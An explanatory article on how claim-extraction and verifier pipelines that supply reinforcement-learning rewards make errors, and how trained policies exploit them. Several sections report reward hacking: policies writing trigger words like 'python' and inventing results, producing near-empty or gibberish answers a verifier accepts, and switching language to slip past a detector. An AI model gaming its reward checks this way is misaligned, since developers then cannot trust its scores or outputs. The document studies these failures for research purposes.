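# Extractor errors when a model is trained against an extraction pipeline

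## What an extraction pipeline does when it supplies the reward

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In chess, the reward comes from the rules of the game. For free text, people can grade the outputs, a second model can learn to imitate those grades, or a program called an extraction pipeline can pull out the checkable part of the text and check it. Extraction pipelines spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used one to train a model to reason. Most open reasoning models now rely on them, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards.

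The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and training shifts that distribution.

### From text to number

Suppose the prompt asks for a short account of Longwood House, and the policy writes some reasoning and then this answer: "Longwood House stands on Saint Helena. Napoleon moved into it in 1815 and died there in 1822. It must have felt like a cage with a sea view." The second date is wrong, since Napoleon died in 1821.

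First, a parser separates the reasoning from the answer, using tags the policy has learned to write. An extractor (a rule, a classifier or another language model) then splits the answer into items. Here it should find three claims: where the house stands, when Napoleon moved in, and when he died there. The cage is a figure of speech, so it yields no claim. A normaliser puts the items into a standard form, replacing "it" and "there" with "Longwood House"; in mathematics, this stage strips spaces and converts 1/2 and 0.5 to the same value. Next, the pipeline fetches a stored reference answer or searches for evidence. A verifier compares the items with this material and marks two claims as supported and one as unsupported. Finally, an aggregator combines the verdicts into a score, here 2/3, or 0.67.

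Choices made at each stage can change the score even when the answer stays the same. An older extractor called SAFE, run on another text about the same house, produced "Longwood House is a place" and three more claims that overlapped with it and with each other. If the extractor in the example added that trivial claim, the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

### Mathematics, facts and rubrics

In mathematics, the pipeline looks for a single final answer. DeepSeek-AI had the policy put it in a fixed place, such as a box, compared it with the answer key by rule, and added an equally weighted reward for correct format. The extractor can be a few lines of code. A listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the last boxed expression. If there is none, it takes whatever follows "final answer", or, failing that, "answer". It gives 1 for an exact match with the reference and up to 0.5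 more for format, so a wrong answer in the correct format still earns 0.5. Other checkers normalise more, such as the one in *Omni-R1* (2026), which strips spacing, punctuation and stock phrases before running an ordered series of comparisons. The extractor can also be a language model. A single prompt in *Libra* (2025) has the model find the final answer, compare it with the reference and check its own comparison.

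Long factual answers have no answer key, so the pipeline checks them claim by claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They broke biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, looked for each fact in Wikipedia, and reported the fraction that Wikipedia supported. The average ChatGPT biography of that time held about 35 such facts and scored 58%. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, kept the scheme but had the extractor skip advice, opinion and fiction, which no search could settle, and replaced Wikipedia with up to ten Google results per claim. They also changed the score, because a plain fraction favours an answer with one safe fact in it. If the extractor finds *n* claims, evidence supports *S* of them, and a full answer in that domain should contain *K*, then

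P = S/n,  R = min(S/K, 1),  score = 2PR/(P + R).

With *K* set at 4, the Longwood answer has P = 0.67 and R = 0.5, and scores 0.57. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilt FActScore with open-source models, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) sped up VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore itself, with GPT-5.

For medical advice or an essay, a designer may instead write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge whether the output meets each one. The items then come from the rubric rather than the text, and extraction means finding any passage that bears on each item. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a reward from checklists of facts. Its judge marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradictory or missing. Recall is the share of all items marked consistent, precision is the share marked consistent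 among the items the answer addresses, and the checklist reward is one third of recall plus two thirds of precision. With ten items, of which six are consistent, two contradictory and two missing, the reward is 0.6/3 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.7. Even when every verdict is right, a rubric can fail because its criteria don't capture what the designer wanted, and Gupta and Joshi note that a better judge doesn't fix this.

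### One training step

FActScore and VeriScore began as instruments for grading finished models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, put VeriScore inside the training loop, for which they first had to cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds. An output with *F* supported claims out of *T* earns

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0],

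where λ and μ are weights, and a malformed output earns −1. The second and third terms are there because precision alone had pushed the policy towards short answers, and precision with detail towards irrelevant ones.

What happens to that number next is simple. Most such training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, 16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and the pipeline scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output *i* from its reward *r*:

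A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Each training update changes the policy's parameters to make the text of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the text of outputs with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how far one update can go, and training often adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model.

Say the pipeline gives 1 to four outputs of the 16 and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each of the four has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the twelve about −0.58. Now let one of the four be wrong in a way that the pipeline missed. Its advantage is 1.73 too, and training reinforces it exactly as hard as the three right ones. If one of the twelve was in fact correct, training pushes it down along with the failures. (When all 16 get the same score, every advantage is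 zero and the group contributes nothing.)

So training uses only the score, not the list of claims, the string in the box or the judge's explanation. The update therefore treats a point given by mistake the same as one the output deserved. The first-stage model in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, which makes about 5.3 million scored outputs, far more than any team could read.

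### Names for the errors

The *proxy reward* is the score the pipeline gives an output. The *true reward* is the score the output deserves given what the designer intended. If two mistakes in a solution cancel out and the final answer is right, the proxy reward is 1. The true reward is 0 if the designer wanted sound reasoning and 1 if the designer wanted only the right number. It is easy to start a training run without having decided between the two.

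A *false positive* is credit given to a bad output or item. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four maths checkers, without training a model on any of them. One checker accepts 10,001 for 10,000 because its numerical tolerance is one part in ten thousand. A *false negative* is credit refused to a good output or item. In the same audit, a correct expression could fail because a full stop came after it. Across the four checkers, the acceptance rate for rewrites that were correct by construction ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

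*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are in fact good, and *recall* is the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based maths checkers and measured precision above 99% with an average recall of 86%. When such a checker accepted an answer, the answer was almost always right, but 14 correct answers in 100 went without reward. (VeriScore uses the same two words for something else, the quality of a response. A response can have high precision in that sense while the verifier that computed it has low precision in this one.)

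Precision also depends on the share of outputs that are correct. If a checker accepts every correct answer and one in a hundred wrong answers, its precision is 99% when half of the outputs are correct. On prompts so hard that only one output in a hundred is correct, about half of what the same checker accepts is wrong.

That is a mild case of *distribution shift*, in which a component receives inputs that differ from those it was built and tested on. A clearer case would be an extractor tested on short English solutions that then has to handle very long ones mixing English and Chinese, which is roughly how the first-stage DeepSeek model came to write during training.

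### The test set stands still

A reported accuracy for an extractor or verifier, such as 95%, describes a fixed collection of outputs, usually from a handful of finished models. Huang and colleagues, for instance, collected 8,000 responses from four models. During training, the same component scores whatever the policy writes at each step, and those scores change the policy. *DeepSeekMath* reports that the policy's outputs differ little from the starting model's at first but differ more later, when the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy.

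FActScore gives an early measurement of how much a metric's error can depend on the source of the text. One automatic version of the metric came within 0.4 percentage points of human graders on biographies by ChatGPT. On biographies by PerplexityAI, a search-based system that often copied its search results, the same version was off by 9.9 points. The two models were from the same period and answered the same kind of prompt, and neither had been optimised against the metric. The 0.4 is also an average over many biographies, so facts wrongly passed cancel facts wrongly failed. Min and colleagues warn that the estimator is imperfect in individual judgements, and GRPO compares individual scores.

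It is not clear how much worse extractor errors get during training. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. They suspect that such audits understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors, meaning false positives that it can repeat often enough for training to reinforce them, but they say nobody has measured this directly.

This suggests an order of work for anyone who runs or evaluates such training. The first step is to understand which errors the policy will learn to exploit and how errors add up from stage to stage. The second is to measure them on the policy's current outputs as well as on a test set. The third is to limit them, which can be done by holding the policy near its starting point, updating the extractor as the outputs change, or combining several extractors. The last is to have people read the highest-scoring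 outputs, where any remaining false positives are most likely to be.

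## Why an extractor that is accurate on ordinary text fails under training

An extractor that does well on a test set can still fail during training, for three reasons. First, the policy may begin to write text unlike the test set. Second, training favours the outputs with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because the extractor happened to make an error that raised them. Third, when some feature of the text causes an error in the policy's favour, training makes that feature more common, so the error recurs. The three are hard to separate in a real run, but they need different remedies. For example, testing the extractor on fresh outputs exposes the first problem but does little about the second.

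### Text the extractor never saw

An extractor can lose accuracy simply because the policy gets better. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based maths checkers, which rejected 14 correct answers in 100 on average. One of them accepted 92% of the correct answers from two models that write long chains of reasoning, and a larger share from weaker models. Stronger models solve harder problems, and the answers to hard problems come in forms that a fixed set of rewriting rules is less likely to match. On general science questions, where answers vary more, the three checkers accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers. The study compared finished models rather than stages of one training run, but a checker would presumably also reject more correct answers from a policy as it improves during training.

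When the extractor underrates a text, it withholds reward that the policy deserved. Overrating does more harm, because the reward then encourages the policy to drift towards the text that the extractor overrates. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies and sorts their uses by whether anything searches for high scores. When a verifier sorts existing recordings, its errors mostly average out, because the recordings were not made to score well. When the same verifier supplies a reward, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, and one rare region of wrongly high scores can make the verifier unusable. A verifier can therefore be accurate enough on average for sorting data but not for training.

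### High scores select for errors

The second cause operates even if the text never changes. Suppose 16 outputs all deserve a score of exactly 0.5, and the pipeline's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 0.68 on average, although that output is no better than the others. With 1,000 outputs, it would be about 0.82. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. The highest estimate in a group should be expected to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own.

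Usually the outputs also differ in true reward, so part of a high score is earned. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_t² and σ_e², the expected error in a score *s* is

σ_e² / (σ_t² + σ_e²) × (s − mean score).

When the two variances are equal, half of any lead over the average is error. If the outputs for a prompt become more alike in quality during training, σ_t shrinks and the share of error grows, reaching four fifths when σ_t is half of σ_e. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales small differences up to the usual size, so an update late in training can come mostly from errors. The reward curve is also affected because, as Wan and colleagues note for robots, the gain measured by a verifier becomes an overestimate once a policy has optimised against that verifier.

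### The same extractor on an easy and a hard prompt

Most pipelines for short answers give pass or fail, and in these pipelines the selection effect depends on how hard the prompt is. For example, an extractor might accept 95% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, where "accept" means that the pipeline gives the reward. The policy's outputs might be good 60% of the time on an easy prompt and 2% of the time on a hard one.

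| Share of all outputs | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 2% |
| Good and accepted | 57% | 1.9% |
| Bad and accepted | 0.4% | 0.98% |
| **Bad share of accepted outputs** | **0.7%** | **34%** |

Suppose the policy is trained until it writes only outputs the extractor accepts, in the same relative proportions as before. (A KL penalty would stop it before this point.) On the easy prompt, hardly anything goes wrong. On the hard prompt, bad outputs that earn full reward rise from about 1% of all outputs to 34%, while good outputs rise from 2% to 66%. The policy is much better than it was, but about a third of its outputs are bad even though the reward curve shows 100%.

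The extractor hasn't changed, and its false-positive rate on a test set is still 1%. On this policy's outputs, however, the rate is 100%, because the only bad outputs the policy still produces are ones the extractor accepts.

GRPO computes advantages within each group of outputs, so when every accepted output in a group is bad, all of the positive advantage goes to bad text. With groups of 16 on the hard prompt, about 37% of groups contain at least one accepted output, and in about 29% of those groups every accepted output is bad.

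*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the bottom row of the table a name. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual term for training on rewards that a program can check.) If p_G is the share of outputs that are correct and accepted, and p_H the share that are wrong and accepted, the hacked share is

q = p_H / (p_G + p_H).

On the hard prompt, q is 34% both before and after training. Selection alone makes accepted outputs more common without changing the mix among them. If q rises on a single prompt, the policy is also moving from good accepted outputs towards bad ones. The paper reserves "reward hacking" for cases where acceptance rises while correctness falls, which doesn't happen in this example.

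A rise in q can be a misleading warning sign when q is computed from counts pooled across prompts, as it is in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. For one easy and one hard prompt from the example, pooled q starts at 2.3%, because nearly all accepted outputs come from the easy prompt. After training, both prompts contribute equally and pooled q is 17%. It has risen sevenfold even though q has not changed on either prompt, so it is safer to track q for each prompt, or at least for each difficulty level.

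### Random errors, systematic errors and the index J

Whether an error can grow during training depends on its cause. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the output is right or wrong, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the text. A systematic error does depend on them. With a random error, an output that scored 0.68 by luck will score about 0.5 the next time, so the policy has nothing to learn from it. But a maths checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 will do so every time, so the policy can learn to exploit the error.

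Whether a policy can exploit a false positive depends on how often it can produce the trigger, the feature of the text that causes the error. The same extractor can therefore be safe with one policy and unsafe with another. A wrong entry in the answer key is also a systematic error, but it affects only one question, so the policy cannot use it to gain undeserved points on others.

For random errors there is a simple theory. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that the pipeline accepts) and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate (the share of good ones that it rejects). If the chance of an error depends only on r*, the expected score is

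ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, and the constant ρ⁺ drops out. What is left is the true reward multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which statisticians know as Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. A verifier that is wrong more often than a coin toss has a negative J, and training on it pushes the policy the wrong way.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) builds a theory of training on this index. As long as J is above zero, the policy should reach the same end point as with a perfect verifier, only more slowly. At zero it should drift, and below zero it should get worse. Some experiments fit the theory well. Gupta and Joshi report one in which the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, leaving J at 0.2. The 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. With half of the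 rewards flipped, where J is zero, it learned nothing.

However, J does not measure how safe an extractor is to train against. In the easy-and-hard example, J is 0.94 on both prompts, but the hacked shares are 0.7% and 34%. At equal J, false positives also do more harm than false negatives. In coding runs with J = 0.3, policies ended at 14.6% when false positives dominated and at 16.0% when false negatives did, against 20.8% with clean rewards. Results also depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts at worst slow learning at the resulting J of 0.4. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same maths test, where the theory predicts no gain. Researchers still disagree about why, and some suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. *Rate or Fate?* itself predicts that, with a KL penalty, the policy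 settles at an intermediate point that depends on J, so even random errors change where training ends.

A deeper limit is that the derivation assumes errors depend only on whether the output is good. When errors are systematic, ρ⁺ depends on the text the policy currently writes. On the hard prompt above, J falls from 0.94 to zero during training because the extractor eventually accepts everything the policy writes, good or bad. By then, a value of J measured before training no longer applies.

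### What planted errors do to training

Measuring the effect of systematic errors requires knowing the true reward of every output, which is rarely possible with real extractors. Egashira and colleagues therefore chose a task with exact answers and introduced the errors themselves. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps, using 256 outputs per step. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when the verifier was perfect.

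They put one error at a time into this perfect verifier. Some errors flipped its verdicts at random. Others made it reject correct answers written in a particular format, accept wrong answers that were close to the right one, or accept any output that contained a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each trained model got right on a single attempt.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
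|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

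Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning, and the policy still ended near the clean result. An exception was OLMo with half of its correct answers rejected, which was still 13.5 points short of the clean result when the run stopped. It isn't clear that it would have caught up. Systematic false negatives did so little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them, for example by dropping its usual format when the verifier rejected it. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct output received any reward. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning, while OLMo learned to write in a way that the language detector misclassified.

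Accepting answers that were nearly right caused a *plateau*. By about step 50, the policy was getting almost every answer close enough to earn the reward. Nearly all outputs in a group then had the same score, which left the policy little to learn from, so its answers never became exact. This is probably the most realistic case in the study for anyone who builds a numerical tolerance into a normaliser.

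The word "python" caused a collapse because the policy took up the whole way of writing that goes with the word. It wrote a program, which nothing executed, and then made up a result. Since the verifier accepted all such outputs, training reinforced the made-up results and the policy lost the arithmetic skill it had. With "Certainly", the policy only added the word to its usual worked solutions, so it kept most of its skill and merely stopped improving.

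Egashira and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. For a trigger *t*, let S_t be the outputs that contain it, and let A*(y) be the advantage that output *y* would have under the true reward. The conditional advantage of the trigger is the average

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), taken over the outputs in S_t.

The conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that the untrained model already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs. The outcome depended on the phrase's initial frequency and its conditional advantage. "Reason step by" was frequent (12.8%) and tended to appear in worse outputs (−0.13). Rewarding it drove the true reward to 0.02, as the policy repeated its instructions and never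 reached an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.14) but was less than half as frequent. In that run the phrase disappeared and the true reward finished at 0.89, plausibly because correct answers became common before the phrase could spread. With "to the result" and "add the first", which tended to appear in better outputs, the true reward plateaued at 0.68 and 0.72.

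Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as frequency times conditional advantage. This product is a useful first screen because anyone with a trusted scorer can compute it from samples of the untrained model, but it doesn't measure how severe the harm will be. In the four cases above, training collapsed when the product was strongly negative, showed no damage when it was weakly negative, and plateaued when it was positive.

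The initial error rate predicted much less. In one comparison, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the original tolerance, so the verifier made fewer errors at the start, and a team comparing the two verifiers on a test set would have chosen it. But training ended worse than with the original verifier, especially for OLMo, apparently because the reward pushed the policy steadily in one direction, towards answers that were too high or too low.

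The planted error's effect also depended on whether the model ever produced the output that triggered it. The error had no effect when training started from an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word "python". The error's consistency mattered too. When the verifier accepted outputs with "python" only 80% of the time, the policy learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it didn't exploit the error. This is a problem for rule-based extractors, because they repeat their mistakes every time.

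The last experiment used a trusted scorer on some of the steps. When it scored one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but the collapse still happened slightly later. Preventing the collapse required using the trusted scorer on every second step. In most runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and contributed no signal, so all the learning came from the trusted steps. The outputs will therefore probably still look strange even when the true reward recovers.

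The three patterns also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms. But the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with deliberately simple errors. Real extractors have many overlapping errors, most of them less clear-cut than a magic word.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues worked with natural errors. To recover correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, they built a hybrid verifier in which a small language model rechecks only the answers that the rules have rejected. The model can therefore add false positives, but it can't reject an answer that the rules have accepted.

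They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, without a KL penalty, and compared several models for the second opinion. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as released, and another was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of good verification. Both are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A third, xVerify-3B, is discriminative and outputs the verdict directly. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored samples of the policy's outputs to provide a reference score, which was not used in the reward. The precision and recall below were measured on fixed answers to problems from the training dataset.

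| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Reward compared with the reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | Stayed close |
| Rules, then model as released | 98.6% | 96.8% | Stayed close |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 98.3% | 97.3% | Diverged near step 450 |
| Rules, then xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | Gap never above 0.004 |

The static numbers do not predict the failure in the third row. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on the answers that the rules rejected. For about 450 steps, the training reward agreed with the reference score. Then the reward rose sharply, and the reference score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce answers with almost nothing in them, or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The two scores separated around step 400 on a second maths dataset and around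 step 200 on general science questions.

The policy trained with the hybrid of rules and the unmodified model averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rules alone, though training took 25.7% longer. With the fine-tuned model in the hybrid, even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, so about three quarters of that gain was lost.

A test by Huang and colleagues suggests why the fine-tuned model failed and the discriminative one held. They attacked a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of manipulated answer. One kind, a misleading opening, fooled the released model in 21.7% of cases and the fine-tuned version in 35.0%. In the main results, no kind fooled xVerify-3B, the discriminative verifier, in more than 1.1% of cases. Their explanation is that a generative verifier has to write out its reasoning first, and the answer it is reading can steer that reasoning, whereas a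 discriminative verifier writes none. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause, although a smaller xVerify with half a billion parameters resisted the attacks just as well. The evidence from actual training comes from a single run.

Nearly empty answers fooled the unmodified model 23.6% of the time in the attack test, yet the policy never exploited this weakness during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, a training run without exploitation is only weak evidence that an extractor is sound, and a team that keeps the same extractor but moves to a stronger policy can't rely on the earlier result.

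### Tests that leaked at a constant rate

Some false positives don't grow under training. If they all did, extraction pipelines would hardly work. The best evidence for this comes from programming. Unit tests run a program instead of extracting claims from text, but their errors are natural, persistent and in the policy's favour, since a wrong program that passes a weak test will pass it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 tasks from a standard benchmark. One group of runs got its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and there was no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model.

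The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points compared with the strict tests but did almost no damage to the policy. On held-out tasks, the two groups ended 0.2 points apart, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not change detectably over 400 steps, going from 14.5% to 15.2%. Fresh 800-step runs with two other models also showed no growth in this share.

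The hacked share stayed where it was, as it should under selection without reinforcement. Most of the wrong programs were of a kind that the untrained models already wrote. Within a group, wrong and right programs that pass earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy from one to the other. The exception is groups in which every passing program is wrong, which were 12% to 14% of those with any passing program. Even in those groups, training had nothing consistent to reinforce. In the task where one wrong result recurred most, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from each other. A gap in the tests for one task also doesn't help with the next, whereas the word "Certainly" worked on every question.

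The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and improved by only two or three points on the held-out benchmark tasks, so training may not have put much pressure on the tests. Of the two models in the longer runs, one gave a clear negative result. For the other, Zhang calculates a 63% chance of missing even a four-point rise. The label "false positive" was also unreliable. Inspection of all 2,821 cases from the main model showed that about 48% were actually wrong programs, and that in most of the others the strict tests were faulty.

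Gupta and Joshi treat growing error during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare an output with a reference answer. The main evidence for it comes from outside reinforcement learning, where a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers by weak models but only 17% of those by strong ones. The few measurements taken during training don't all agree. In one study of medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the output didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge but showed no such trend under a strong one. A short run can also miss this kind of failure. The fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues agreed with the reference score for about 450 steps before it failed.

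## How errors add up across the stages of a pipeline

A pipeline can be unreliable even when each stage is accurate. Suppose five stages can go wrong (the parser, the extractor, the normaliser, the search for evidence and the verifier), and each handles 95% of items correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of items get through without a mistake. For a response with 20 claims, the chance that all 20 get through without a mistake is about 0.6%, so nearly every score contains some error.

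### Why the product misleads

The product gives the share of items that no stage got wrong. It doesn't give the share with a correct verdict, and it doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower the score.

Multiplying the stages' accuracies also assumes that their errors are independent. If five stages each fail on 5% of items, 95% of items get through without an error when the failures all fall on the same items, and 75% do when the failures never overlap. The product is about 77%, which is close to the worst case. Correlated errors raise this average, but they also concentrate in one kind of text, and a policy that learns to write that kind of text gets past several weak stages at once. Some correlation is likely, because a hard topic or a tangled sentence can cause errors at every stage. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight outputs for the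 same prompt, though the difficulty of the prompt may explain part of it.

Errors can also cancel. An extractor might change a false date to the right one, and the verifier might then wrongly reject the corrected claim, so the verdict "unsupported" is correct for the original sentence. If every error flipped the verdict, about 80% of verdicts would be right after five stages.

Finally, each 95% figure was measured on clean input. After an upstream mistake, the next stage receives input of a kind that was rare in its test set. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give a hypothetical case. A sentence calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". The search finds a building architect named John Miller, and the verifier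 correctly reports that the evidence supports the claim. Only the extractor made a mistake, but the pipeline marks the original sentence as supported based on evidence about another man.

Researchers in language processing knew about this problem long before large language models. Their systems also ran in chains, where one program analyzed the grammar of a sentence and another used the result to label who did what to whom. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, traced much of the damage to passing on only the single best guess at each stage. They treated the chain as a Bayesian network and sampled from each stage's full distribution, which improved results on two tasks. The factuality pipelines that now supply rewards mostly still pass on a single output, a list of claims from the extractor with no record of which ones were uncertain.

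### A response with 20 claims

Suppose a response makes 20 claims and reliable sources support 14 of them, so its true precision is 0.70. The extractor returns 13 of the supported claims and 2 of the 6 unsupported ones, so precision among the extracted claims is 13/15, or 0.87. The verifier then judges the 13 supported claims correctly but also passes one of the 2 unsupported ones, which raises the final score to 14/15, or 0.93.

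Both components would do well if tested separately. All 15 extracted claims are in the response, and the verifier gave the right verdict on 14 of them. But the score is 0.23 too high, and 0.17 of that comes from the extractor. The four unsupported claims it dropped are not counted in the denominator, and no later stage receives them, so the score would still be 0.87 with a perfect verifier.

Losing claims is harmless on average if the loss is even. Had the extractor dropped five claims at random, the expected precision would have stayed at 0.70. What matters is whether it loses false claims more often than true ones. If it returns a share *a* of the supported claims and a share *b* of the unsupported ones, then

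odds after extraction = (a/b) × odds before extraction,

where the odds are the number of supported claims divided by the number of unsupported ones. Here *a* is 0.93 and *b* is 0.33, so the odds rise from 2.3 to 6.5. An extractor that misses half of everything has a/b = 1 and leaves the ratio unbiased, while one that misses only a few claims can distort it badly if nearly all of those claims are false. A single figure for coverage hides this difference, so a test should measure *a* and *b* separately.

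### What claim extractors lose

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors, including their own, Claimify, by running them with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft Copilot. For the second column of figures, they split each sentence into pieces of information and counted how many of the checkable pieces the claims captured. For the third, they added the missing context to each claim, repeated the search with Google and checked whether the verdict changed.

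| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable information captured | Claims whose verdict changes with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

VeriScore's extractor looks nearly perfect to anyone who only checks whether its claims are faithful to the text. It also left out 44% of the checkable information. The figures don't show whether the missing part was more often true or false, so *a* and *b* remain unknown. (A language model did the grading, but a human review agreed with 97% of its coverage labels.)

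When missing context changed a verdict, it more often made the claim supported than unsupported. With VeriScore's extractor and Google search, 7.4% of claims were supported only because context was missing, and 4.5% were unsupported for the same reason. The first kind of change was more common with all four extractors and both search engines tested. This makes sense, since a vaguer claim is easier to support.

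Claimify has a different gap. When it cannot resolve an ambiguous sentence, it leaves out the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. That caution is reasonable in a fact-checker, but when Claimify is used for a reward, the policy gets no penalty for an ambiguous false sentence. Li and colleagues trained the extractor for their reward on about 10,000 examples produced with Claimify's method, so that extractor may have the same gap.

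It isn't obvious that a pipeline should split text into claims at all. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, write the accuracy with and without splitting as

A_split = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r),

A_whole = A(k_o) × (1 − e_r).

A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Complexity is lower for the separate claims (k_d) than for the original text (k_o). E_d is the error from splitting, e_r is the error from one search, and E_r is the accumulated error from many searches. Splitting makes the verifier's work easier, but every extra claim adds errors. This is the simple product again, with the same assumption of independence. Hu and colleagues did not measure E_d and E_r separately.

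Their experiments show the trade-off. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, to score the pipeline's verdicts. On inputs made from a single claim, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 when the extractor had to produce nine claims. On inputs made from nine claims, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six extracted claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

The best choice also depends on the verifier. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's extractor raised a weak verifier's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. An extractor that improves accuracy may therefore reduce it after a team upgrades its verifier.

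Hu and colleagues found that FActScore's extractor tended to split text into too many overlapping claims, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. Having a language model criticise and then revise the list of claims raised accuracy with FActScore's extractor from 57.9% to 67.0% on a set of ChatGPT answers. They also describe another remedy, Core, which filters the finished list to keep only the key claims.

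Whether splitting a claim into smaller ones helps can depend on the evidence the search finds, so a test of the extractor alone would miss the effect. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. On another dataset, where the smaller claims had no such evidence, splitting lowered F1 by 0.07.

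### How training lines the errors up

On ordinary text, errors at different stages only occasionally coincide. Training makes them coincide more often because it rewards the outputs where this happens.

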